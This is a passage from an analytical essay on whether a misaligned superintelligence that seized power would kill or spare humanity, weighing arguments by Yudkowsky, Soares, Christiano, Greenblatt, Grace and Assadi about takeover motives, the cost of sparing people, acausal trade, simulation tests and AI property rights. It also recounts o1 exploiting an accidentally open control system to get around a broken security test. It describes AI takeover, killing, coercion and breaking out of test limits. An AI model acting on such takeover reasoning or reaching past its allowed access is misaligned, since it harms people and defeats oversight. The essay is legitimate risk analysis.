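But people can't build a rival AI without advanced chips, the factories that make them and a great deal of electricity, and a superintelligence could eliminate all of these without killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe the aim as removing humanity's *ability* to create competing AIs, or becoming so strong that no competitor would matter. One commenter on Soares's post argued that a superintelligence could assign several AI police officers to every human, using few resources compared with what it takes to keep the human alive.

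This motive is therefore strongest early on, when an AI can neither guard everyone nor be sure of beating a rival. It could still lead to an enormous number of deaths, because billions of people would struggle to get food and clean water without electricity and factories. But it would give the AI hardly any reason to hunt down people in remote places, such as herders in Mongolia.

### Deaths in a struggle for control

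An AI that had not yet taken over might kill people to do so. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of humanity, since they would be less confident of winning by gentler means. Christiano notes that a weak AI might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly, and the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it is that one would benefit from something like a pandemic. But an AI might need human allies for a time, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

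AIs might also fight one another. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would hardly change the total resources that AIs eventually control, but in a war it could decide which AI gets them. Each side might therefore strip farmland or seize power stations that people need, even if it would prefer to spare those people. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

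A struggle of this kind could kill billions, but winning it would not require killing everyone, and killing everyone would be difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to find out how difficult it would be. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

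They decided that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team could not rule out extinction. They judged that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, though an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. Releasing enough greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

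According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it made extinction its objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep operating after human society collapsed.

Vermeer's team deliberately asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. The obstacles they found are most serious while humans still run the world. An AI that had already taken over would not need to hide or persuade anyone, and could spend centuries reaching people in the most remote valleys. Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, but he did not examine waste heat or the loss of sunlight, neither of which requires an AI that wants anyone dead. His work is good evidence that a takeover attempt could fall far short of extinction, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in the centuries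 after a successful one.

### Goals about humans that living humans serve badly

An AI with preferences about humans is not indifferent to them, but it may still be bad for existing humans. Christiano mentions that it could simply dislike people. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might pick up odd preferences about humans because they feature so prominently in its training. He expects this to cause relatively few deaths, since an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

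Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried about preferences that sound kind. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they compare an AI with such preferences to people who want to preserve nature but would gladly edit out the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit them too, to fit its other preferences. If it wanted free people to get what they wish for, it might grant every wish, including the first wish anyone made for humanity to end. It might copy everybody's brain into a computer to save matter. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

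*Resources for Chapter 5* argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI that wanted human approval, for example, might find living people a slow and unreliable source of it. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined crude simulated humans who praise the AI's work around the clock.

Whether everyone dies in such a world depends partly on what counts as death. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI turns someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent, or copies their brain into a computer when they would object on reflection. Soares likewise doesn't consider humanity spared if an AI replaces people with an "optimized" imitation. By these standards, humans could be extinct even if the planet were full of creatures that looked like them. Real people might also survive without being free, for example if an AI kept them apart so that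 they couldn't hurt one another, or governed them forever by the values of the 2020s.

For people to do well, the AI would have to care about the individuals who exist and about what they would choose for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that a narrow target, and Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit in the right way is almost as hard as giving it good values in full. Christiano thinks this is far too confident. He argues that preferences form messily and that there are many plausible ways for a mind to care a little about the civilisation that made it. No superintelligence exists to test either view, and the examples in the supplement show only that slight concern can go wrong, not how often it would.

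## What it would cost to leave humans alive

Christiano thinks even a faint preference could decide whether people live, because an AI would gain so little by killing them. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, and he complained that Soares had not discussed the amount. If he is right, anyone who expects an AI to kill everyone has to explain why it would lack even a very weak reason to spare them.

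### Sunlight

Earth blocks sunlight over a disc of area πr², where r is Earth's radius. By the time the Sun's light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d².

Earth's radius r is 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is 150 billion metres, so Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky applies this share to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, to get a price of $77 for Earth's sunlight.

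A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farms would need much more than that, because crops turn only a small part of the light they receive into food, but an AI could still feed everyone with a small fraction of the total.

The calculation counts only the Sun's energy. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, which an AI could use to make computers. If the AI took the Sun apart, a gap in its energy collectors would no longer let sunlight reach Earth. To keep people alive, it would have to leave the whole star alone or light and heat Earth by other means. Artificial light might still take little of the AI's resources, but people would then depend on lamps that the AI could switch off.

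Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that sparing humans would take little of a superintelligence's resources. He argues that Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to a stranger who asks, but won't because he has no wish to. Even if Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more than two billion things he could buy. Yudkowsky was answering people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. He is right that this doesn't follow, but his argument leaves open whether an AI might have some small wish to spare people.

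Yudkowsky also expects at least one AI to want that last sliver of sunlight, because companies train AI systems to be persistent. His example is o1, which OpenAI tested on a computer security exercise in 2024. A fault in the test had prevented the program o1 was supposed to break into from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had accidentally left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. Yudkowsky adds that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

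In the o1 test, the model persisted at a task that people had set, which is very different from wanting all the Sun's energy. The point about companies is stronger, because a single ambitious AI could take the sunlight no matter how many easygoing ones there were.

### Delay

If an AI that has just taken over still has all its factories on Earth, leaving people their cities, their farmland and a bearable climate might mean giving up most of the resources it could use that year. But a patient AI would instead care about how much this early restraint reduces the resources it eventually gets.

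That reduction is small because the universe is so large. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light could in principle reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light-years away, but the expansion of space would prevent it from ever reaching anything further. Each year of delay brings this limit about one light-year closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about 3 ÷ 16 billion of the reachable galaxies, or two parts in ten billion. The loss from a month's delay is about one part in sixty billion.

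In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could grow at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, then resume. Leaving Earth undamaged would cause a longer delay, because the AI would have to do more of its early building in space. Greenblatt guesses that this would add less than three years, and probably less than one. Even a three-year delay would lose the AI only about six parts in ten billion of the resources it could otherwise reach. Once it had spread to other galaxies, giving humans a whole star would take a far smaller share than that.

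These calculations assume an AI that values a galaxy in the distant future as much as one today. If it instead valued each year 10 percent less than the year before, a month's delay would make it lose nearly 1 percent of everything it hoped to gain, hundreds of millions of times more than a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and might prefer to make a deal with humans.

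Delay would also put an AI behind its competitors. If AI industry doubled every three months, an AI that paused for a month would end up with about a fifth less industry than a rival that did not pause.

### How much concern is enough

Suppose an AI values everything it could do with all its eventual resources at 1, and values human survival at w on the same scale. If sparing humans takes a fraction f of those resources, the AI gets 1 − f + w by sparing them and 1 by killing them, so it spares them if w is greater than f. If f is a billionth, any w above a billionth is enough.

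Even a billionth of the reachable universe is an enormous amount. A reader of the notes on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself. It would gain only 10 units from a star that humans used, so it would give people no more stars than they need to live. Killing all eight billion people would lose it 8 billion units, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid that. But a galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion stars, worth 100 trillion units to this AI. If the delay needed to save everyone lost it even one such galaxy, it would kill them, although it cares about every one of them.

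Another reader made this objection to Greenblatt. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans might always prefer another use for the galaxy it would have to give up to save them.

Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would devote about a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to human survival, however much it had. He gives the example that most fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics answered that this attitude would be odd in a superintelligence, since in humans it may just come from an inability to grasp large numbers.

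Greenblatt accepts that an AI would have no special reason to keep existing humans alive if it cared only about the final arrangement of matter. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would in theory also kill everyone, since it could use their atoms to make something happier. So it matters a great deal whether the AI cares about the people who already exist. If it did, it would have a reason not to harm them, and that reason would not weaken as its other opportunities grew.

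### Whether an AI would care at all

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring at least a little whether existing weak creatures get what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and he thinks they would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to such kindness. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

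Kindness is also more likely if AI preferences are as messy as Christiano expects, because the more separate parts they have, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them will favour weak creatures. AI systems learn from human writing too, and their developers reward them for seeming kind. None of this guarantees kindness, but Christiano cannot see how anyone could be almost certain that AI will lack it.

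Soares doubts that humans are kind in this sense. In the debate under his post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. The fish as they are now might regard that as a disaster. Another participant loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not be bothered by a future with no chickens in it.

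Christiano answered that most people trying to help another species would ask it what it wanted, and would try something else if it objected. Another participant added that anyone worried about spoiling the aliens' lives could leave them alone. These replies work well against the fish example, because humans can tell an AI that they don't want to die. They work less well against the chicken example, because people know that chickens avoid pain and still raise billions of them for slaughter, even though many people who eat chicken also care about animals.

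Oliver Habryka, another participant, expects kindness to weaken as an AI thinks harder about its values. The AI might ask why the creatures that happen to exist deserve more consideration than better ones it could create. He expects he would reach this view himself if he reflected long enough. Christiano does not believe that humans would lose 99 percent of their kindness by reflecting. A third person argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its reflection away from conclusions it found horrifying. Habryka replied that the process need not feel horrifying to the AI. He is deeply horrified by the reasoning that leads some people to care only about pleasure and pain, but those people evidently were not.

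Christiano's argument seems strong enough to make it unreasonable to be certain that humans would die. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting them to survive, because humans are a single example and not an especially reassuring one. Soares conceded during the exchange that an AI was somewhat more likely than he had first thought to keep people and warp them in a direction it preferred.

### Deals with other powers

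An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if someone else would pay it to. In the simplest case, the AI could later meet an alien civilisation that liked humans and sell it the humans, or access to them. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care whether species like ours survive, and even a few of them could cover the small cost of keeping humans alive.

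The reader with the example about stars was much less hopeful. He thought these aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way, sad that humans were gone even if a trillion happy beings lived elsewhere. Someone else pointed out that some buyers might want living people in a healthy solar system, but others might want frozen specimens or the chance to study an unusual species. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered as bad as death.

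Some writers also think an AI could bargain with beings it never meets, through what they call acausal trade. Each side works out what the other would want and would do in return, and keeps its half of the bargain because it expects the other to do the same. Humans in another part of reality, where people had kept control of AI, might offer an AI there something it valued if AIs elsewhere spared their humans. A related idea is that an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that similar agents far away will cooperate too. Christiano thinks this would give an AI a tiny reason to care about whatever matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares said it had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely.

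Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues against the belief that agents who reason this way would be friendly to one another. He mentions a suggestion that an AI obsessed with paperclips might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates his objection. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Whatever the other does, each player does better by betraying, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because the copy will make the same choice, but it should betray someone who will cooperate no matter what.

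Humans who had already lost control of the world would have no leverage over the AI, because nothing they did would depend on how it treated them. A bargain would therefore require a third party who would give the AI something only if it spared them. Soares's argument refutes the idea that clever agents are generous by nature, but it does not rule out such a third party.

### The chance that it is only a test

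An AI that had apparently taken over might wonder whether it was inside a simulation that people had built to see how it would behave. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces this idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. It also appears briefly in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

Suppose the AI assigns probability p to being in such a test, and the testers would reward mercy with a share R of their own resources. If p is small, the AI does better by sparing humans when p × R is greater than f, the share of resources it would give up by sparing them in the real world. If f is a billionth and R is a thousandth, p need only be just over one in a million. Christiano thinks humans would gladly give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. If some civilisations keep control of their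 AI, they could therefore set aside enough resources to run such tests and give the rewards.

It is hard to say who would run such tests. Humans who lose to an AI could not, so the testers would have to be aliens, or humans in parts of reality where things had gone better. One reader expected such humans to be rare. If an AI kills everyone here, he thought, the causes will probably be strong enough to have killed almost everyone in similar worlds too, and the few survivors would have little to bargain with. Other testers might also reward different behaviour, such as freezing humans or ignoring them, and an AI that took this reasoning seriously would have to add up all the rewards it might get.

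A few people have tried to put such thoughts into AI systems. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, offers future AIs instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes giving AI systems a worldview called Simulation Theology. He bases it on the claim that psychopaths behave better if they believe that someone is always watching and that punishment is inevitable. A superintelligence might see through a belief that its makers had designed to control it. Nelson's argument is harder to dismiss, because the AI only has to be unsure.

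### Estimates

Most published estimates of these risks assume that a takeover has happened, so they cannot be compared directly with Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, which also allows for the possibility that no takeover happens. Someone who thought a takeover was 20 percent likely, and extinction 25 percent likely after a takeover, would put the chance of extinction by this route at 5 percent.

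| Source | Event, given an AI takeover | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Another commenter on the same post | More than 99% of people die | 50%, later 20% |
| The same commenter | Everyone dies | About 33%, before the revision |
| Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research | Everyone dies within 300 years because of the takeover | About 25% |
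| The same notes | Average share of living people who die | About 50% |

Christiano's event is much less severe than extinction, since half of humanity could survive it. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares was unsure whether he would put the probability that people end up dead above 90 percent, leaving aside the possibility that distant aliens might buy copies of them.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have at least some small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20 percent likely that something would stop a small motive from being enough. Together these give roughly a 70 percent chance that people survive the AI's industrial expansion for this reason. He improves the odds slightly to allow for AIs that care a lot about humans or do not want to expand quickly, which leaves a 15 percent chance of extinction from that expansion. He adds 4 percent for AIs that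 actively want people dead and 5 percent for the takeover itself, and rounds the total to 25 percent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die anyway.

Greenblatt's estimate depends almost entirely on the 85 percent. The reader with the stars thought an AI was only 10 to 15 percent likely to care even a little, counting both its own preferences and trade. With that number in place of 85 percent, Greenblatt's method would give a chance of extinction well above 80 percent.

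Greenblatt became a little less optimistic while discussing the notes. In one comment he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people at about 35 percent, up from about 25, and the chance of something like extinction at about 25 percent. He also gave a 35 percent chance there that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, though elsewhere he put the chance that they would be kind enough at roughly 50 percent. He considers trade the more important reason. He put the chance that it would give AIs enough incentive at about 75 percent, assuming they cared about acausal trade and nobody was offering more for a different outcome.

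All of these numbers are judgements, so they are better evidence of where people disagree than of how likely anyone is to survive.

### Alive without rights

An AI that spared humans to satisfy a small preference, or to please a buyer, would not need to let them own anything. How they lived would depend heavily on why it kept them.

If a misaligned superintelligence cared about what existing people want, it might leave them on Earth or move them to comfortable shelters. The shelters could be a kind of reserve, where the AI decided how much land people had and how many children they could raise. Soares does not rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid that the AI had turned into a computer.

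If a misaligned superintelligence wanted humans only for science or future trade, it might keep just a few. Ten thousand people could preserve the species, and by Greenblatt's definition humanity would not be extinct, but more than 99.999 percent of the people alive today would be dead. This is why he estimates deaths separately from extinction.

The AI might also keep no living people, and instead scan their brains and store the records, which Greenblatt guesses would take about a trillionth of its resources. One of his readers thought an AI hoping to trade would prefer this, because it could later sell the records to almost any kind of buyer, or use them to recreate people for buyers who wanted them alive. Greenblatt counts people as dead if their records are never run, but he expects an AI with any motive to run the records to do so, since this would use a tiny share of its resources.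 People would still disagree about whether the result was survival. Another reader thought many religious people would rather die than have an AI copy them into a computer and trade them to aliens for a zoo.

Survival could be worse than death. One participant in the debate with Christiano asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have an equally small part of some crueller human preference, such as a desire to see its enemies suffer or to hold arbitrary power over others. He thought he might, for selfish reasons, prefer a misaligned AI that killed everyone.

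People could therefore survive without property rights. An AI could take every house, farm and bank account on Earth and still keep eight billion people alive in shelters for less than a billionth of what it would eventually own. But their survival would depend on the AI, or whoever was paying it, continuing to want them alive. If AI systems had reasons of their own to respect property rights, people could be safe even if those systems didn't care whether they lived.

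## How property rights could protect people who have no power

Katja Grace at first doubted Hanson's claim that law could protect people from machines much stronger than themselves. She reasoned that a powerful AI would rob a person whenever the property was worth more than the trouble of stealing it plus anything its owner could produce with it. She later changed her mind somewhat, because she had considered one AI facing one person and assumed that the result would also hold for many of each. A burglar who is much stronger than a bedridden widow still isn't stronger than everyone who would defend her.

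### Siding with the victim

Grace starts from a group without law, in which no member is stronger than all the others combined. The strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The group as a whole would do better to stop fighting, but whoever is strongest at the moment gains by continuing. Law ends the fighting if the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked. Under this arrangement, called coalition enforcement, a victim needs no strength of her own to be protected.

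Grace uses "law" to mean this commitment, not whatever a parliament has passed. If politicians made it legal to steal from Lebanese people, she would call that breaking the law, because a majority would have abandoned people it had promised to defend. By the same standard, AIs that voted to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere would be breaking the law. Her definition doesn't prevent such a vote, so she still has to explain why a majority would keep defending a minority it could profitably rob.

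Part of her answer is that plotting is dangerous. Anyone who proposes a seizure can expect punishment unless a majority changes sides at the same moment. The plotter has to approach that majority without alerting anyone who would report him. The people he approaches also risk punishment, even for keeping quiet, so they have good reason to expose him. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a plot that needs 500 recruits has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret, while a plot that needs only two has a 98 percent chance.

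The number of powerful parties therefore matters a great deal. Grace points out that three agents who were together as powerful as everyone else would find a takeover much easier to organise than millions would. Adding powerless people makes little difference, so a world with a million strong and independent AIs might be about as stable with eight billion feeble humans in it as without them.

She also argues that after a successful seizure, many of the winners should expect a real chance of being among the next victims. They now belong to a smaller group that has shown it will rob its weaker members. Everyone in it has more reason to expect others to join the next attack, which makes joining safer and holding back riskier. Some might be confident of always being on the winning side, but they could not make up a majority by themselves.

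### Whether it would work without sympathy

The danger of plotting and the fear of being next don't depend on human nature. Grace worries that two other supports of law, compassion and the tendency to conform, might. The fact that nobody organises a movement to rob the left-handed is poor evidence for the strength of law, because most people would find the idea repellent anyway. The behaviour of sociopaths doesn't show whether law would hold without compassion either, because they live among people who would punish them.

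Grace suggests looking instead at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, some foreigners, hated minorities and the dead. She thinks they usually fare much better than they would without law, though she says she hasn't looked into it extensively. She also notes how easily a majority can rob a minority under the guise of justice. Courts honour the wills of the dead, but even this is an imperfect test, because the heirs who benefit are alive and can complain.

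She expects that creatures with less empathy would find it somewhat easier to recruit a majority against a minority, though she doubts that empathy accounts for much of today's stability. Conformity keeps most people loyal to the existing order, but it may also make the rest follow faster once enough people switch sides. AIs with excellent judgement might have even more reason than humans to copy one another.

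### Alaska and the AIs that expect to retire

Guive Assadi's argument relies on people's fear of being the next to lose their property. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers, so his employer gains if AI development continues. This is a reason to check his assumptions carefully, but readers can follow his argument without taking much on trust.

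In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder whether they were next, though he accepts that other Americans also care about Alaskans. People who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing, so even the robbers would find less to buy. His main historical example is the collapse of production under War Communism in Russia.

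He describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that parties settle on because each expects the others to. In his view it doesn't require affection, shared values, a balance of force or even direct trade. He doesn't think it comes from instinct either. Many hunter-gatherers make successful hunters share their kills, and ridicule, shun or sometimes murder those who refuse. If humans had to learn to respect large private fortunes, AIs might learn to as well. But sympathy may still help keep those fortunes safe now.

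Alaska is a weak test of how much the fear of being next matters, because Alaskans have other protections. American households are worth well over $100 trillion, so dividing Alaska's trillion dollars among the other states would raise their wealth by less than 1 percent. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for the podcast AXRP, added that Alaskans own guns and would put up some fight, and that his own position is much like an Alaskan's. Alaskans also do useful work. Humans who lived entirely on their savings among superintelligences would lack most of these protections.

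Assadi argues that some AIs would be in a weak position too. He imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing ability. The A AIs can do some useful work, but they see the B and C AIs improving and expect to become obsolete as humans did. If the stronger AIs took humans' property because humans were useless, the A AIs would have to worry about their own savings. They would therefore oppose the seizure even if they had never met a human.

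### What an AI would gain from a seizure

A simple model illustrates how strong this fear would need to be. Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs took everything from humans and divided it in proportion to what each already had, each AI's wealth would grow by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*).

Each AI would also bear some losses. Let *k* be the fraction of its wealth that it loses in the conflict, *d* the fraction that it loses because frightened owners work and invest less, and *p* the added chance that other AIs later take everything it has. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth gains from the seizure if

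*s*/(1 − *s*) > *k* + *d* + *p*.

| Human share of wealth | Gain to each AI, before losses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% |

When humans own 1 percent, an AI gains about 1 percent by seizing their share. A *p* slightly above 1 percent would be enough to deter it, even if the conflict cost nothing and output didn't fall. The people who would suffer most from marginalisation might therefore also be the safest from theft, because an AI would have little to gain from robbing them.

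The table is less reassuring about the years before that, because humans own nearly everything now. If AIs became strong enough to seize human property while humans still held half of all wealth, a successful seizure would double each AI's wealth, and a 1 percent risk of having its own property seized next would not deter any AI. In this model, humans are safer if AIs become rich before they become strong enough to take over.

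The gain from taking human property is also larger if fewer AIs share it. A group that owned a tenth of all AI wealth could increase its own wealth by about 10 percent if it took everything humans had and kept it all. But the AIs outside the group would gain nothing and face a higher risk of losing their own property next, so they would have a strong reason to stop the group.

Impatience weakens deterrence too. Suppose an AI values wealth 10 percent less for each year it has to wait, and expects any attack on itself to come 20 years after the attack on humans. That loss would then matter only about 12 percent as much to the AI as an immediate one, so *p* would have to exceed 8 percent to deter it from taking the last 1 percent.

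Some motives don't fit the model. An AI might attack people to stop them from building a rival, as Soares and Yudkowsky fear, in which case how much they owned would hardly matter.

### Whether people could make theft expensive

Weak groups can sometimes inflict losses on anyone who tries to conquer them. Assadi mentions insurgencies and thinks humans might still be able to destroy things AIs wanted, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

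In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observes that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. He argues that poorer contenders have more reason to fight, so they put a larger share of their resources into conflict. The richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough.

Suppose that each side's share of the spoils is proportional to its fighting effort raised to a power *m*, which measures how decisive conflict is. If one side makes ten times the effort of the other and *m* is 1, the weaker side still gets 9 percent. If *m* is 3, it gets 0.1 percent. A superintelligence with much better weapons, planning and information would probably make conflict very decisive and have far more resources to fight with. Hirshleifer's paradox is therefore more likely to help humans against slightly stronger AIs than against a superintelligence.

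Defence might help for longer. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) distinguishes weapons, which people use to take property, from fortifications, which protect it. It examines a possible equilibrium in which nobody spends anything on weapons and every claim to property is fully secure. Roughly, if houses are easy to protect and hard to break into, nobody becomes a burglar. *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* (Grossman, 2004) lists the obsolescence of fortifications as one factor affecting whether rivals can settle peacefully. Fortifications designed by humans would quickly become obsolete if AIs kept improving.

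People could pay AIs to design and guard their defences instead. But a guard strong enough to keep out other AIs could also rob its employer, unless others would punish it. So people who pay for protection would still need a coalition that sides with victims.

### Taking property only from the unproductive

Filan thought that Assadi's AIs might not be frightened. The stronger AIs could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. As long as the A AIs did useful work, the stronger AIs would leave them alone to keep them working. The A AIs could see this, so a seizure from idle humans would not make them fear for their own property, and *p* in the model would fall towards zero.

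Assadi answered that the A AIs would one day stop being useful but would still own what they had saved, which would put them in the same position as the humans. A rule that lets the productive rob the idle is bad for anyone who expects to become idle, including the A AIs.

This answer depends on two probabilities. The first, *o*, is the chance that an AI becomes obsolete while it still owns property. The second, *q*, is how much a seizure from humans would raise the chance that other AIs later rob that AI for being obsolete. Then *p* = *o* × *q*. If *o* is 50 percent, *q* must be a little above 2 percent to protect a human share of 1 percent. If *o* is 5 percent, *q* must be above 20 percent.

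An AI's *o* could stay low if developers or other AIs upgraded it. Filan expects AIs to be easier to upgrade than humans, because designers can make them upgradable. Assadi replied that humans might also be able to keep improving themselves and so stay useful. *o* could also stay low if progress ended once AIs reached physical limits, because nothing better would then replace the best AIs. Assadi thinks tastes and social arrangements could keep changing even then, so an AI perfectly suited to one fashion might be useless in the next.

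Assadi doesn't discuss the possibility that an AI could pass its property to a successor with the same goals. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, doesn't need to own the factory itself. It could give the factory to a newer system that also wants paperclips, and a rule against idle owners wouldn't affect that system. The AI would have to fear obsolescence only if it couldn't build a successor it trusted, which is the problem humans face with AI now. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that care about their own future or can't reliably pass on their goals.

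Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might hesitate to seize human property, he argues, because they employ or trade with AIs that do expect it. After a seizure, the weaker AIs might refuse to work or demand higher pay to cover the risk. If the strongest AIs spent 40 percent of their income on the work of weaker ones, a permanent 5 percent rise in the price of that work would cost them 2 percent of their income every year, more than the 1 percent they could gain by taking everything humans own.

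Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could also kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. That would be more tempting than a human war of conquest, since human conquerors can't fill the land they take with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might threaten to destroy their own computers, leaving nothing to steal. He added that if small, cheap AIs were best at simple repetitive jobs, the conquerors would end up having to build more of them. Filan thought that owners of valuable computers would make them harder to destroy, and both agreed that this is an open question.

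*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) gives a more precise account of the fear of being next. In its simplest example, a majority can get rid of everyone else. A group of two generally doesn't last, because the stronger member can get rid of the weaker one. A group of three lasts unless one member is disproportionately powerful. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be at the mercy of the stronger, so she refuses.

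The same fear doesn't protect everyone in a group of four. Three members can expel the fourth and stop there, because a group of three is stable. When power is fairly equal, Acemoglu and his colleagues find that only groups of certain sizes, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15, can end up ruling.

Extending their example to someone with almost no power shows that she isn't safe. If the other members form a stable group without her, they can expel her and stop there. If they don't, some smaller group among them is stable, and it can expel her along with the others it doesn't need. The stronger members' fear of being expelled next can protect her only if they are unsure where the expulsions would end or expect their own strength to change. Continuing AI progress might create that uncertainty, so Assadi needs that progress for more than *o*.

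Human behaviour towards animals gives another reason for doubt. Filan observed that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs will one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about AI successors, whereas AIs will certainly know that newer AIs are coming. He also noted that animals don't follow a rule against killing, so nobody who kills one is breaking an agreement. But Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian, so thinking about powerful successors does not seem to have changed how most of them treat weaker creatures.

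### One AI stronger than everyone else

Assadi says his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching from the present property system to another. He considers three alternatives: a single superintelligent AI owns everything, only AIs with superhuman powers of coordination own property, or property is reserved for AIs because they are AIs.

The simplest way for Assadi's argument to fail is for one AI to become more powerful than everyone else combined. Such an AI doesn't have to fear a majority uniting against it, needs nobody's work, and can't be the next to have its property taken. In the model, *k*, *d* and *p* are then all about zero, so even a tiny human share is worth taking. Assadi accepts this, and told Filan that the risk of human extinction or slavery would be between 5 and 10 percent even if AIs had property rights. He said the possibility of a single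 AI getting far ahead of everyone else was a large part of the reason.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why promises don't help in this situation. It describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. People often keep promises because they will deal with each other again and can punish a betrayal later, but that doesn't work when the betrayal kills the victim.

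Humans facing one dominant AI would have no way to defend their property. The AI might sincerely intend to respect their property rights, but it would lose nothing by changing its mind. A coalition of other AIs could enforce those rights, as long as it was stronger than whichever AI it had to restrain.

### The speed of AI progress

One AI is more likely to get that far ahead if AI improves quickly. If the leading developer is three months ahead of its rivals and AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, its software is about 1.4 times as efficient as theirs. If efficiency doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 13 doublings, and the leader's software is about 8,000 times as efficient.

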